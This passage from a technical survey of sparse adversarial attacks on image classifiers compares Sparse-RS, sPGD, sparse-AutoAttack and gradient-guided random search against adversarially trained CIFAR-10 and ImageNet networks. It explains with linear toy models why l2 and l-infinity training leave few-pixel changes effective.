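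The same study tested attacks that limit both the number of changed pixels and the size of each change. The size limit depends on how much the image varies around a pixel, so a pixel in a uniform area can't change at all. With 50 pixels changed under this rule, the plain MNIST network kept 49.2% accuracy and the l-infinity-trained network 88.2%. A version of CornerSearch with the same limits left 90.0% on the l-infinity-trained network, so hidden gradients probably don't account for the high figure. On CIFAR-10, with 100 pixels changed, accuracy was 27.6% on the plain network, 50.4% with l-infinity training and 53.2% with l2 training. Conventional adversarial training therefore helps against sparse changes when each change is limited in size, although unrestricted changes reduced the MNIST network's accuracy to zero.

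### Random swaps (2020)

Sparse-RS, the random search that beat a JSMA-like attack on undefended CIFAR-10 networks, drops CornerSearch's rankings altogether. At every moment it holds a set of k changed pixels, each at an extreme colour, and it repeats three operations:

1. Restore q of the changed pixels to their original colours.
2. Choose q other pixels at random and give each a random extreme colour.
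3. Run the new image through the network, and keep the swap only if it brings the network closer to an error.

The attack measures closeness to an error by the margin on ordinary networks, where lower is closer, and by the cross-entropy loss on adversarially trained ones, where higher is closer. On adversarially trained networks, the number of pixels swapped at a time, q, starts at 80% of the budget, or 16 pixels out of 20, and halves at set points until it reaches one or two. Each trial requires one pass through the network and no gradient.

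It seems odd that blind choices could find a good set of 20 pixels among 1,024. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* explains it with a simple model. Suppose that 50 of the 1,024 pixels are helpful, that each of these lowers the margin by the same amount, and that the attack succeeds once its set of 20 contains ten of them. If the set holds j helpful pixels, a random one-pixel swap improves it with probability

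$$p_j = \frac{20 - j}{20} \cdot \frac{50 - j}{1004}$$

This is about 5% at the start, when j is zero, and 2.2% when only one helpful pixel is missing. The expected waiting times for the ten improvements add up to about 300 steps. An attack that chose pixels the same way but moved to every new set, better or worse, would have to hit ten helpful pixels at once, which would take about 70 million steps.

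The calculation assumes that pixels don't interact, which is roughly true of small swaps in the networks the paper examined. An attack that accepts every step relies on its gradients and stops making steady progress if they are misleading, whereas Sparse-RS wastes only the time it spends on rejected swaps.

### Sparse-PGD, sparse-AutoAttack and σ-zero (2024 and 2025)

Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, returned to gradients with an attack known as sPGD. Its main idea is to separate where an image changes from how it changes. The change is a product of a full set of colour changes p and a mask m, which is 1 at the pixels the attack alters and 0 elsewhere:

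$$\delta = p \odot m$$

The colour changes follow ordinary l-infinity PGD, with sign steps and no limit except the valid range. The mask is harder to optimise, because a pixel is either in it or not. Zhong and Liu therefore give every pixel a continuous score $\tilde m$, raise or lower the scores along the gradient, and put the k pixels with the highest scores into the mask:

$$\tilde m \leftarrow \tilde m + \beta \, \frac{\nabla_{\tilde m} L}{\|\nabla_{\tilde m} L\|_2}$$

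Small changes in the scores often leave the same k pixels ranked highest, so the attack can get stuck. If the mask stays the same for three steps in a row and the network still classifies the image correctly, the attack draws new random scores.

sPGD has two versions, and neither is better on every network. The projected version updates colours only at the pixels currently in the mask. The unprojected version also updates colours outside the mask, which widens the search but makes it less faithful to the image given to the network.

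Sparse-AutoAttack (sAA), also by Zhong and Liu, runs unprojected sPGD first, then projected sPGD on the images that the first attack failed to break, and finally Sparse-RS on the images that both failed to break. Each attack gets 10,000 iterations.

Zhong and Liu tested an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and ten networks with conventional adversarial training, at a budget of 20 pixels. They ran CornerSearch on only 1,000 images because it is slow, and the other attacks on the whole test set. On one network, CornerSearch took 604 minutes to process 1,000 images, while Sparse-RS took 59. The table gives the range of robust accuracy for each kind of training. For each network, the sPGD column uses the result from the better of the attack's two versions.

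| Training | Clean | SparseFool | CornerSearch | PGD₀ | sPGD | Sparse-RS | sAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, one network | 93.9% | 17.5% | 1.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| l-infinity, four networks | 84.6–92.4% | 49.4–54.5% | 26.7–33.1% | 21.4–29.3% | 9.0–9.9% | 6.1–8.5% | 5.3–6.7% |
| l2, four networks | 89.8–95.2% | 55.0–64.2% | 30.4–43.8% | 17.2–31.8% | 5.8–15.8% | 10.5–18.8% | 4.9–14.1% |
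| l1, two networks | 76.2–80.7% | 60.8–65.4% | 32.3–35.0% | 37.1–39.8% | 17.9–18.1% | 24.6–25.0% | 16.8–16.9% |

CornerSearch and PGD₀, the strongest attacks of 2019, left a fifth to a third of the images correctly classified on the l-infinity-trained networks. The newer attacks together left about 6%. The 46.0% robust accuracy that Croce and Hein measured on their l0-trained network may therefore be too high, because CornerSearch determined it.

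The l1-trained networks were the most robust, which makes sense because an l1 limit favors attacks that concentrate their changes on few features. They also had the lowest clean accuracy, and changing 2% of the pixels still made them misclassify about four in five of the images they had classified correctly.

Attacks that search for the smallest change have done less well at a fixed budget. σ-zero (2025) uses gradient descent to minimise a smooth approximation of the number of changed features. In the tests of *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, it left nine l-infinity- or l2-trained CIFAR-10 networks with 18.8% to 37.1% accuracy at 20 pixels. On two adversarially trained ImageNet networks, however, it was about as strong as the best attack in the study at 50 pixels. The CIFAR-10 comparison may be somewhat unfair to σ-zero, which minimises the number of changed features, because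 the test counted changed pixels.

### Why random search can win

Sparse-RS beat both versions of sPGD on all four l-infinity-trained networks that Zhong and Liu tested, although it uses no information about the network's internals. They attribute this to gradient masking, which they say arises because the set of allowed changes is not convex. For example, if two changes each alter 20 pixels and have none in common, their average alters 40 and exceeds a 20-pixel limit. After a gradient step, the attack must bring the change back within the limit, which can move the image in quite a different direction from the gradient.

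*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* blames the simpler fact that sPGD keeps every step whether or not it helps. The paper tests this by running the same attack, with the same gradients, under two rules. On a CIFAR-10 network with l-infinity training, robust accuracy was 4.6% when the attack kept only swaps that lowered the margin and 26.1% when it kept all of them. On one with l2 training, the figures were 6.4% and 24.4%.

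These results favour the second explanation for recent CIFAR-10 networks. The networks' gradients still help an attack that checks each move, so "masking" overstates the problem. Masking still describes the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues better, because both gradient attacks did much worse on it than on the plain network.

sPGD sometimes beats random search on adversarially trained models. It did better on all the l2-trained networks, and it does better on large images, where random search has far more pixels to try. Zhong and Liu trained an ordinary network on German traffic signs enlarged to 224 × 224 pixels and allowed the attacks to change up to 600 pixels. Robust accuracy was 18.0% under Sparse-RS and 0.3% under each version of sPGD. sPGD also did much better on CIFAR-10 when the attacks ran for fewer than about 1,000 steps.

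### Gradient-guided random search (2026)

Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), the attack that *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* introduces, combines Sparse-RS's habit of checking each swap with a gradient that suggests which swaps to try. It starts with k random pixels at random colours. Each step then does the following:

1. Compute the gradient at the current image.
2. Estimate how far the margin would fall if each unchanged pixel took its best extreme colour.
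3. Estimate how much each changed pixel contributes at present.
4. Draw q pixels to add, favouring high estimates, and q pixels to remove, favouring low contributions.
5. Give the new pixels their best extreme colours and run the image through the network.
6. Keep the swap only if the margin falls.

The estimate for a pixel i outside the set is

$$\Phi_i = \sum_c |g_{ic}| \, r_{ic}$$

where c runs over the three colours, $g_{ic}$ is the derivative of the margin, and $r_{ic}$ is how far the colour's value can move in the direction that lowers the margin (up to 1 if the derivative is negative, down to 0 if it is positive). Suppose a pixel has the values (0.2, 0.7, 0.5) and the derivatives (−2, 1, −0.5). Raising red to 1 should lower the margin by 1.6, lowering green to 0 by 0.7, and raising blue to 1 by 0.25. The pixel scores 2.55, and its new colour would be (1, 0, 1). Like TJSMA, the estimate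 takes account of how far each value can still move.

GRS standardises the scores to values z with mean 0 and variance 1, then draws pixels with probability proportional to $e^{z/T}$ instead of always taking the highest-scoring ones. For additions T is 4, so a pixel two standard deviations above the average is 1.6 times as likely to be added as an average one. For removals T is 1, so such a pixel is 7.4 times as likely to be removed. GRS relies more on the gradient for removals because the gradient was more reliable for them in the paper's ImageNet measurements. After a failed swap, GRS excludes the pixels it just tried until a later swap succeeds or too few others remain.

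The next table gives the robust accuracy of the nine adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, with 20 changed pixels and 10,000 steps per attack. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* lists no clean accuracies, so those below come from Zhong and Liu, who tested models with the same training method and network type as eight of the nine.

| Network and training method | Clean | GreedyPixel | σ-zero | sPGD, projected | Sparse-RS | sAA | GRS |
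|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity: PreAct ResNet-18, generated data | 87.4% | 49.3% | 23.3% | 9.4% | 7.2% | 6.3% | 4.6% |
| l-infinity: ResNet-18, proxy distributions | 84.6% | 50.5% | 23.4% | 10.0% | 9.2% | 7.6% | 5.0% |
| l-infinity: WideResNet-28-10, modified loss | 92.2% | 48.6% | 20.1% | 9.1% | 6.5% | 5.6% | 3.4% |
| l-infinity: WideResNet-28-10, diffusion models | 92.4% | 48.2% | 18.8% | 8.7% | 5.8% | 5.2% | 3.1% |
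| l-infinity: XCiT-S12 transformer | – | 60.9% | 28.3% | 9.7% | 16.3% | 8.9% | 8.5% |
| l2: PreAct ResNet-18, helper examples | 90.6% | 58.0% | 31.3% | 9.3% | 13.3% | 7.5% | 7.9% |
| l2: ResNet-18, proxy distributions | 89.8% | 58.4% | 26.9% | 6.3% | 10.9% | 4.7% | 6.4% |
| l2: WideResNet-28-10, diffusion models | 95.2% | 69.4% | 37.1% | 10.7% | 13.5% | 9.0% | 7.5% |
| l2: WideResNet-28-10, data augmentation | 91.8% | 63.1% | 35.4% | 15.4% | 18.2% | 13.7% | 11.8% |

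sAA leaves between 4.7% and 13.7%, and GRS between 3.1% and 11.8%. The difference is statistically significant in favour of GRS on six networks and in favour of sAA on one, the l2-trained ResNet-18. GRS also needs less computation. If a backward pass counts as two forward passes, a full GRS run takes the equivalent of 30,000 forward passes per image, while sAA takes up to 70,000.

The researchers who developed GRS also ran the comparison. This matters less than usual for robust accuracy because anyone can verify a successful attack, and they rechecked every success with a fresh pass through the network. The ranking of the attacks is less certain because they tuned GRS partly on these networks, though with different test images, while running the older attacks mostly with published settings.

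Even these figures are upper bounds. Counting an image as broken if either sAA or GRS breaks it lowers the range to 2.6–11.1%. Two runs of an earlier version of GRS with different random starts lowered it to 2.4–10.6%.

### The same budget for ordinary and adversarially trained networks

Training against l-infinity or l2 attacks gives some protection against sparse attacks, since an ordinary network fails at much smaller budgets. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* measured three small CIFAR-10 networks at several budgets. The table gives their robust accuracy under sAA.

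| Changed pixels | Ordinary PreAct ResNet-18 | l-infinity-trained PreAct ResNet-18 | l2-trained ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.7% | 44.3% | 59.7% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 23.6% | 31.3% |
| 15 | – | 10.8% | 13.2% |
| 20 | – | 6.3% | 4.7% |
| 30 | – | 0.7% | 0.0% |

An attacker has to change about 20 pixels to harm the adversarially trained networks as much as changing five harms the ordinary one. That is a real improvement, but adversarial training may not account for all of it, because the l-infinity-trained network also learned from generated images. The protection disappears by 30 pixels, or 3% of the image.

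The table also shows why one budget is not enough to rank defences. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, argue for measuring accuracy over the whole range of budgets, because two models' accuracy curves can cross. Here the l2-trained network is well ahead at five pixels but slightly behind at 20. That crossing depends on the attack, however. Under GRS, the l2-trained network is still ahead at 20 pixels, and if the results of GRS and sAA are combined, the two networks are nearly level at 3.8% and 3.9%.

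### ImageNet

The same paper tested five ImageNet networks on 1,000 images each. One is an ordinary ResNet-50, and the other four were adversarially trained against l-infinity perturbations. Of these four, two came from Hadi Salman's group, one came from Eric Wong's group, and one is an XCiT transformer. The table gives the robust accuracy of each network.

| Network | sAA, 20 pixels | sAA, 50 pixels | sAA, 100 pixels | GRS, 50 pixels | GreedyPixel, 50 pixels |
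|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 17.6% | 2.6% | 0.3% | 3.3% | 42.2% |
| Salman ResNet-18 | 11.4% | 4.2% | 1.3% | 4.0% | 19.0% |
| Salman ResNet-50 | 19.1% | 7.6% | 3.7% | 7.7% | 34.1% |
| Wong ResNet-50 | 16.9% | 7.6% | 4.6% | 6.7% | 31.5% |
| XCiT-S12 transformer | 46.1% | 28.4% | 14.7% | 26.4% | 58.6% |

Fifty pixels are 0.1% of an image of this size, whereas 20 pixels are 2% of a CIFAR-10 image, so the percentages for the two datasets aren't directly comparable. With 20 pixels, the three adversarially trained convolutional networks do no better than the ordinary one, within the uncertainty of a test on 1,000 images. At 50 and 100 pixels they are a few points ahead. The paper doesn't give the networks' clean accuracies, which are needed to calculate how much each loses under attack. If adversarial training lowered clean accuracy, as it usually does, the 20-pixel attack removed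 fewer correct answers from the adversarially trained networks than from the ordinary one.

The transformer is the clear exception, with 28.4% left at 50 pixels. One model with its own training recipe is too little evidence to credit transformers in general, and the CIFAR-10 transformer was only slightly ahead of the other l-infinity-trained networks. The attacks also seem further from their limit on this model. Sparse-RS left 40.3%, the better version of sPGD 30.5% and GRS 26.4%, while sAA and GRS together left 23.4%.

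### How a weak search flatters a model

GreedyPixel, another attack from 2025, ranks pixels using a gradient saliency map computed at the clean image, then changes them one at a time without updating the ranking. With 20 pixels, it left the nine adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks at 48.2% to 69.4% robust accuracy, between five and sixteen times as much as GRS did. Judged by GreedyPixel alone, l2 training might appear to protect most images against sparse attacks.

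Testing an undefended model reveals the mistake. With ten pixels, GreedyPixel left the ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 36.8% robust accuracy, while sAA left it with 0.1%. On ImageNet, the ordinary ResNet-50 kept 42.2% under GreedyPixel, more than any of the three adversarially trained convolutional networks, but it had the lowest robust accuracy of the four under sAA. Scionis and colleagues point out that high robust accuracy can come from a strong defence or a weak attack. Running the attack on an ordinary network first is a simple way to tell which.

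GreedyPixel did poorly partly because the test cut its list of pixels to the first 20, or to whatever the budget was. This kept the attack from trying pixels further down the list when the early ones failed.

Unlike GreedyPixel, JSMA recomputes its saliency map after every change, so GreedyPixel's results can't be taken as results for JSMA. Neither Zhong and Liu nor the GRS study tested JSMA, so it is unknown how much recomputing the map would help on these nine networks.

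## Why l2 and l-infinity training leaves sparse changes open

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training usually covers changes of l-infinity size up to 8/255 or l2 size up to 0.5. An attacker who moves 20 colour pixels from one extreme to the other changes 60 features by 1 each. This change has an l2 size of √60, or about 7.7, and an l-infinity size of 1. Both are far above the training limits, so a low training loss does not guarantee that the classifier will resist it.

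### Comparing the sets of allowed changes

The table gives the largest size that each kind of change can have under the four measures.

| Change | Features changed | l1 | l2 | l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity radius 8/255 | 3,072 | 96 | 1.7 | 0.03 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 radius 0.5 | 3,072 | 28 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 20 full pixel changes | 60 | 60 | 7.7 | 1 |
| MNIST, l-infinity radius 0.3 | 784 | 235 | 8.4 | 0.3 |
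| MNIST, 15 full pixel changes | 15 | 15 | 3.9 | 1 |
| MNIST, 32 full pixel changes | 32 | 32 | 5.7 | 1 |
| MNIST, 112 full pixel changes | 112 | 112 | 10.6 | 1 |

Actual sparse changes are often somewhat smaller, because a feature that starts at 0.5 can move by only 0.5. If all 60 features started there, the l2 size of the 20-pixel change would be 3.9, which is still nearly eight times the training radius. An l-infinity attacker on CIFAR-10 can make a larger total change, as measured by l1, than the sparse attacker (96 versus 60), but has to spread it over the whole image.

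Both training sets contain 20-pixel changes, but only at reduced size. Each of the 60 features can move by 0.03 in the l-infinity set, or by about 0.06 in the l2 set if all move equally. A network that resists these small changes may also resist the full-size ones, but training doesn't include those.

On MNIST, by contrast, JSMA's change is smaller in l2 than some of the changes the network trained on. JSMA changed about 32 pixels on average in the original experiment, which gives an l2 size of 5.7, while a change within the l-infinity training radius of 0.3 can reach 8.4. But each pixel JSMA changes moves by 1, more than three times as far as training allowed.

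These sizes also undermine an early claim about the best-known MNIST network. Mądry and colleagues tested their l-infinity-trained network with an l2 version of PGD and reported quite good accuracy even at a radius of 4.5, where the changes are large enough to confuse people. Croce and Hein's CornerSearch fooled the same network with 15 pixels on all 500 images it tried. Fifteen full pixel changes have an l2 size of at most 3.9, so all those altered images lie within the 4.5 radius. The network therefore had no l2 robustness at that radius on those images, and PGD failed to find adversarial changes that existed.

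### A linear classifier under three attacks

A linear classifier makes it possible to calculate exactly how much each attacker can do. Suppose the margin is

$$m(x) = w \cdot x + b$$

with one weight $w_i$ per feature. A change δ alters the margin by $w \cdot \delta$, so the attacker wants this product to be as negative as possible. If we ignore the limits of the valid range, the largest possible losses of margin are

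$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{l-infinity, radius } \varepsilon: &\quad \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon \|w\|_1 \\
\text{l2, radius } \varepsilon: &\quad \varepsilon \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i w_i^2} = \varepsilon \|w\|_2 \\
\text{l0, budget } k: &\quad \text{the sum of the } k \text{ largest } |w_i|
\end{aligned}
$$

An l-infinity attacker moves every feature by ε against the sign of its weight, so each feature reduces the margin by $\varepsilon |w_i|$. An l2 attacker does best by moving opposite to the weight vector, which reduces the margin by ε times the vector's l2 norm. An l0 attacker who may change each feature by up to 1 picks the k features with the largest absolute weights and changes each by the full amount. JSMA, which ranks features by their derivatives, would find these same features if it used the derivative of the margin.

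Suppose two classifiers each have 100 features and a margin of 2. The first has a weight of 0.1 on every feature. The second has a weight of 1 on ten features and zero on the other 90.

| | 100 weights of 0.1 | 10 weights of 1, 90 of zero |
|---|---|---|
| Margin lost at l-infinity radius 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Margin lost at l2 radius 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Margin lost to five full changes | 0.5 | 5 |
| Full changes needed for an error | 21 | 3 |

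An l-infinity test gives the same result for both classifiers because their weights have the same l1 norm, 10. Fully changing five input features, however, leaves one with a margin of 1.5 and the other with a margin of −3. Their margins differ under an l2 test, but both classifiers still pass it at radius 0.5.

The formulas also limit how badly a classifier that passes a test can fail against sparse attacks. If a linear classifier survives every l-infinity change of size 8/255, the l1 norm of its weights is less than 32 times the margin. One weight could account for the whole norm, so a full change to one feature could reduce the margin by almost 32 times its original value. If the classifier survives every l2 change of size 0.5, no single weight can exceed twice the margin. Neither test rules out an error from one changed feature, but the l2 test puts a much tighter limit on how far the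 margin can fall.

That difference may help explain why Croce and Hein's l2-trained MNIST network resisted 15-pixel attacks better than the l-infinity-trained one. But the comparison involves only two deep networks, and attack strength may account for some of the gap.

### Why the penalties pull in opposite directions

The same formulas suggest how each form of training distributes weight across features. Suppose two features both point to the correct class, and a unit of weight adds 1.0 to the margin on feature A and 0.9 on feature B. An l-infinity attacker removes the same amount of margin per unit of weight on either feature, so the best classifier puts all its weight on feature A. Against an l2 attacker, the best classifier divides its weight between A and B in the ratio 1.0 to 0.9. A full change to feature A then removes the whole margin of the l-infinity-optimal classifier but only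 55% of the l2-optimal classifier's margin.

Training against a sparse attacker who can change only one feature favors dividing weight evenly between A and B, because the damage the attacker can do depends only on the largest weight. Such training therefore makes a classifier rely on more features, whereas training against l-infinity attacks can make it rely on fewer.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove that robustness to one type of change must come at the expense of robustness to another in a simple statistical setting. Their theorem covers lp-bounded changes and spatial ones. A small model shows how such a conflict can arise between l-infinity and one-feature attacks. It makes these assumptions:

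- The two classes, +1 and −1, are equally likely.
- One strong feature equals the class 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise.
- Each of 1,000 weak features has random noise of variance 1 around a mean of 0.1 for class +1 and −0.1 for class −1.
- Within each class, all the features are independent.

An l-infinity attacker with radius 0.2 can shift every weak feature so that its mean matches the other class's mean. A sparse attacker can instead flip the strong feature between 1 and −1 and leave the weak features unchanged.

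When the l-infinity attacker alters an input of class −1, the input's strong feature still usually equals −1, but its weak features now have a mean of +0.1. When the sparse attacker alters an input of class +1, the input's strong feature now usually equals −1, and its weak features still have a mean of +0.1. The altered inputs follow the same distribution although their correct labels differ, so no classifier can tell them apart. The same holds with the classes exchanged. Any label a classifier gives such an input is wrong for one of the two attacks, so the classifier's accuracies under the two attacks can't add up to more than 100%.

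| Classifier | No attack | l-infinity, radius 0.2 | One feature, change of up to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the strong feature | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Averages the weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

Adversarial training at radius 0.2 would favour the classifier that follows the strong feature, but changing one number is enough to fool that classifier. The change has an l0 size of 1 and an l1 size of 2, so the same conflict arises whether attacks are limited by l0 or l1 size.

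The conflict between l-infinity and sparse robustness depends on the l-infinity radius. At a radius of 0.05, the weak features keep half of their average signal, and the classifier that averages them is right 94% of the time. It is still 99.9% accurate against one-feature changes, so it resists both attacks quite well. A theorem of this kind therefore doesn't show that l-infinity training must harm sparse robustness on every dataset.

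Tramèr and Boneh also found trade-offs on MNIST and CIFAR-10 similar to those in their formal setting. Croce and Hein's CornerSearch results are consistent with this on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10, where l-infinity training helped a little against the attack.

### Thresholds in the MNIST network

The MNIST network is small enough to show what l-infinity training taught it. Mądry and colleagues examined two adversarially trained copies that differed only in their random starting weights. The first layer has 32 filters, but both copies used just three of them, and each of those three had a single non-zero weight. Instead of looking for edges or curves, such a filter processes each pixel on its own and computes

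$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha x - \beta) = \max(\alpha x - \beta,\, 0)$$

where x is the pixel's brightness and α and β are constants. The output stays at zero until the pixel is bright enough. With α = 1, a pixel darker than β − ε can't affect the output if the attacker may move it by at most ε.

With α = 1, β = 0.5 and the training radius of 0.3, a black pixel can rise only to 0.3, where the output is still zero, so the filter erases the attacker's change. The filter does not protect against a sparse attacker, who can turn the pixel white and raise the output from 0 to 0.5, the same output a real white stroke produces.

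A threshold can also hide a pixel's effect from a gradient-based attack. Below the threshold, the filter's output is constant, so its derivative is zero. If all three filters are constant near black, JSMA's forward derivative is zero for every black pixel, and its saliency map can't identify which ones to brighten. This remains an inference because Mądry and colleagues don't give the filters' constants, but it would explain the gradient masking that Croce and Hein's results suggest on this network.

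The thresholds don't explain all of the network's l-infinity robustness. In both copies, the second layer also had fairly sparse weights, and the output layer had uneven biases that seem to make the network less likely to predict certain classes. When the researchers built these features into networks by hand, without adversarial training, a simple PGD attack fooled them on every test image. Thresholding also suits MNIST particularly well, because most of its pixels are nearly black or nearly white. A threshold can separate those two groups at a radius of 0.3, but a colour photograph has many brightness levels that matter.

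### Sparser gradients and less sparse attacks

Researchers can't interpret the weights of larger networks as easily as those of a linear classifier, but they can measure the gradient of the loss, which plays the same role for small input changes. If an l-infinity attacker moves every feature by a small ε, the loss rises by about ε times the l1 norm of this gradient. Training against such attacks should therefore lower that norm and, by the argument for linear classifiers, may concentrate the gradient on fewer features.

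Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, prove a version of this for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and two classes. They let the number of training examples and neurons grow without limit while the attack radius and the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) shrink to zero in a fixed proportion. Under these conditions, some sequence of trained networks approaches a classifier that has the lowest possible expected loss and, among all such classifiers, minimises

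$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[ \|\nabla f(x)\|_1 \right] + \alpha\,[f]$$

Here f is the classifier's output, $[f]$ measures how large the weights must be to produce it, and α is the limiting ratio of weight decay to attack radius. If the training attacks are limited in l2 norm instead, the gradient's l2 norm replaces its l1 norm.

The proof also requires the data to fill a bounded region with positive, continuous density. It covers a variant of adversarial training that matches the standard method only for certain losses, which don't include the cross-entropy loss that practitioners normally use. For a deep network trained at a radius of 8/255, the theorem is a plausible explanation, but the experiments are stronger evidence.

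Lunk and colleagues tested ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, with five random seeds per setting, and ready-made ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet. In both cases l-infinity training lowered the l1 norm of the gradients and increased the share of near-zero entries. They also calculated the Hoyer measure of sparsity, which for a gradient g with d entries is

$$\frac{\sqrt{d} - \|g\|_1 / \|g\|_2}{\sqrt{d} - 1}$$

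The Hoyer measure is 0 when all entries have the same size and 1 when only one is non-zero. The classifier with 100 equal weights scores 0, and the one with ten weights of 1 and 90 zeros scores 0.76. Hoyer sparsity rose with the training radius on both datasets. Training with l2 attacks on CIFAR-10 lowered the gradient's l1 norm too, but the Hoyer measure hardly changed, and it fell at larger radii.

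The increase in gradient sparsity can be modest in absolute terms. When Lunk and colleagues trained small two-layer networks to distinguish frogs from ships in CIFAR-10, average Hoyer sparsity was about 0.12 with ordinary training and 0.20 with adversarial training. For an image with 3,072 features, these values correspond to gradients spread evenly over 2,390 and 1,980 features. A histogram for an ImageNet network likewise shows that most gradient entries are very close to zero but few are exactly zero.

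Most of these measurements concern the gradient for the correct class, while JSMA also needs the derivatives for the wrong classes. On a hummingbird picture, the gradients for "goldfish" and "tennis ball" were also sparser in adversarially trained networks. This suggests the pattern extends to the derivatives JSMA uses, but one picture is weak evidence.

#### Attacks that spread after training

Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, attacked nine architectures on four image datasets, before and after adversarial training, and counted the pixels that each attack changed. Attacks near the l1 end of their range usually changed more pixels after training, and on adversarially trained transformers they changed almost the whole image. If adversarial training concentrates gradients, attacks might be expected to change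 fewer pixels instead. The researchers concluded that adversarial training is particularly effective against sparse attacks.

Several parts of the experiment make that conclusion too broad:

- The training attacks had an lp limit with p drawn at random between 1 and 2. The networks had therefore trained on changes that can be fairly concentrated, and none had conventional l-infinity training.
- The researchers set the attack size separately for each network, so that accuracy fell to a third of its original value. A more robust network needed a larger change to reach that level, and a larger l1 budget leaves room to alter more pixels.
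- No attack limited the number of changed pixels. The count included pixels that barely moved, and an attack that changed most of the image may have overlooked a small set of pixels that would have worked.

The search method also affects how many pixels an attack changes. Duhme and colleagues compared an attack that used an exact l1 limit with a different algorithm that used p = 1.01, which is almost the same limit. The exact l1 attack changed more pixels on most networks.

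*How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) gives another reason not to treat an l1 attack as a sparse one. They kept the l1 budget fixed and limited how far any single feature could move. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with an l1 budget of 4, one attack succeeded 96.0% of the time without the limit and 92.7% with a limit of 16/255 per feature. Four full feature changes could use up the whole budget without the limit, but at least 64 features must change to use it up with the limit.

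Across 18 combinations of attack and ordinary network, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their success with limits of 32/255 or less, while the effective number of changed features nearly tripled. Ordinary networks can thus be about as vulnerable to a moderately spread l1 change as to a concentrated one. Results for adversarially trained networks were less uniform, so the finding doesn't generally apply to them.

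#### How both findings can be true

Adversarial training can make the gradient sparser and still force the attacker to change more features, because it also makes the gradient smaller. Three linear classifiers, each with 100 features and a margin of 2, illustrate this.

| Weights | l1 norm | Hoyer sparsity | Margin lost at l-infinity radius 0.1 | Full changes needed for an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
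| 100 of 1 | 100 | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| 20 of 0.25, 80 of zero | 5 | 0.61 | 0.5 | 9 |
| 100 of 0.05 | 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 41 |

Suppose the first row is an ordinary network and the second is the same network after l-infinity training. The trained network's weights are much sparser, yet an attacker has to change nine features instead of three because each feature has less influence. The training has helped against both kinds of attack, but sparse changes still fool this network much more easily than the classifier in the third row, which does equally well against the l-infinity attack and withstands 40 full changes.

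Real CIFAR-10 networks behave somewhat like the first two rows, since adversarial training means an attacker has to change more pixels, but still not many.

None of these studies tested whether sparser gradients cause the remaining weakness to sparse attacks, so that link is an inference. Lunk and colleagues measured gradients and ran dense attacks, while Duhme and colleagues measured attacks without relating them to gradients. A direct test could take networks with the same clean accuracy and l-infinity robustness but different gradient sparsity and compare their accuracy when an attacker may change 20 pixels.

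The explanation also fits l-infinity training better than l2 training, because l2 training leaves Hoyer sparsity about the same. Yet l2-trained CIFAR-10 networks fall to similarly low accuracy at 20 pixels. This may be because a sparse change can have an l2 norm of up to 7.7, while the training radius is 0.5.

### How well a gradient predicts a full pixel change

In a linear classifier, the derivative gives the exact effect of a change of any size. In a deep network the derivative itself changes as the pixel moves. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* puts a limit on the resulting error. Let $g_i$ be the derivatives of the margin with respect to the C colour values of pixel i, let v be the change to those values, and let $\lambda_i$ bound how quickly the derivatives vary as the pixel moves. If the rest of the image stays the same, the true change in the margin, Δm, satisfies

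$$\left| \Delta m - g_i \cdot v \right| \le \frac{\lambda_i C}{2}$$

The proof follows the pixel from its old colour to its new one. At each point on this path, the derivatives differ from their starting values by at most $\lambda_i$ times the distance covered so far. The resulting errors add up to at most $\lambda_i \|v\|_2^2 / 2$ over the whole path. No colour value can change by more than 1, so $\|v\|_2^2$ is at most C.

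For example, the error for a colour pixel with C = 3 and $\lambda_i$ = 0.4 can be as large as 0.6. If the gradient predicts that changing the pixel will lower the margin by 0.9, the true reduction is between 0.3 and 1.5. The change is therefore certain to help, but it may not help more than changing another pixel with the same $\lambda_i$ and a predicted reduction of 0.7. The predictions would have to differ by more than 1.2 to guarantee which pixel is better.

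If no colour value moves by more than 8/255, the bound on the error for the pixel is about 1,000 times smaller than for a full change, while the predicted effect is only about 32 times smaller. PGD also recomputes the gradient after every small step, whereas JSMA, with its usual step of 1, uses one derivative for the whole distance from black to white.

The bound doesn't show how large the errors are in practice. The researchers didn't estimate $\lambda_i$, and networks with ReLU neurons meet the smoothness assumption only piecewise. Instead, they ran a search on 12 CIFAR-10 and five ImageNet networks, paused it partway through, and tested single-pixel changes to compare the gradient's predictions with the actual effects.

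The table shows the results just before step 1,000. It gives Spearman's correlation for the order of the pixels and Pearson's correlation, which also runs from −1 to 1, for the size of the effect.

| Networks | Order of pixels to add | Size of effect when adding | Order of pixels to remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary (1) | 0.00 | −0.09 | 0.14 |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity training (5) | 0.22 to 0.28 | 0.17 to 0.19 | 0.07 to 0.37 |
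| CIFAR-10, l2 training (4) | 0.11 to 0.27 | 0.10 to 0.28 | 0.36 to 0.44 |
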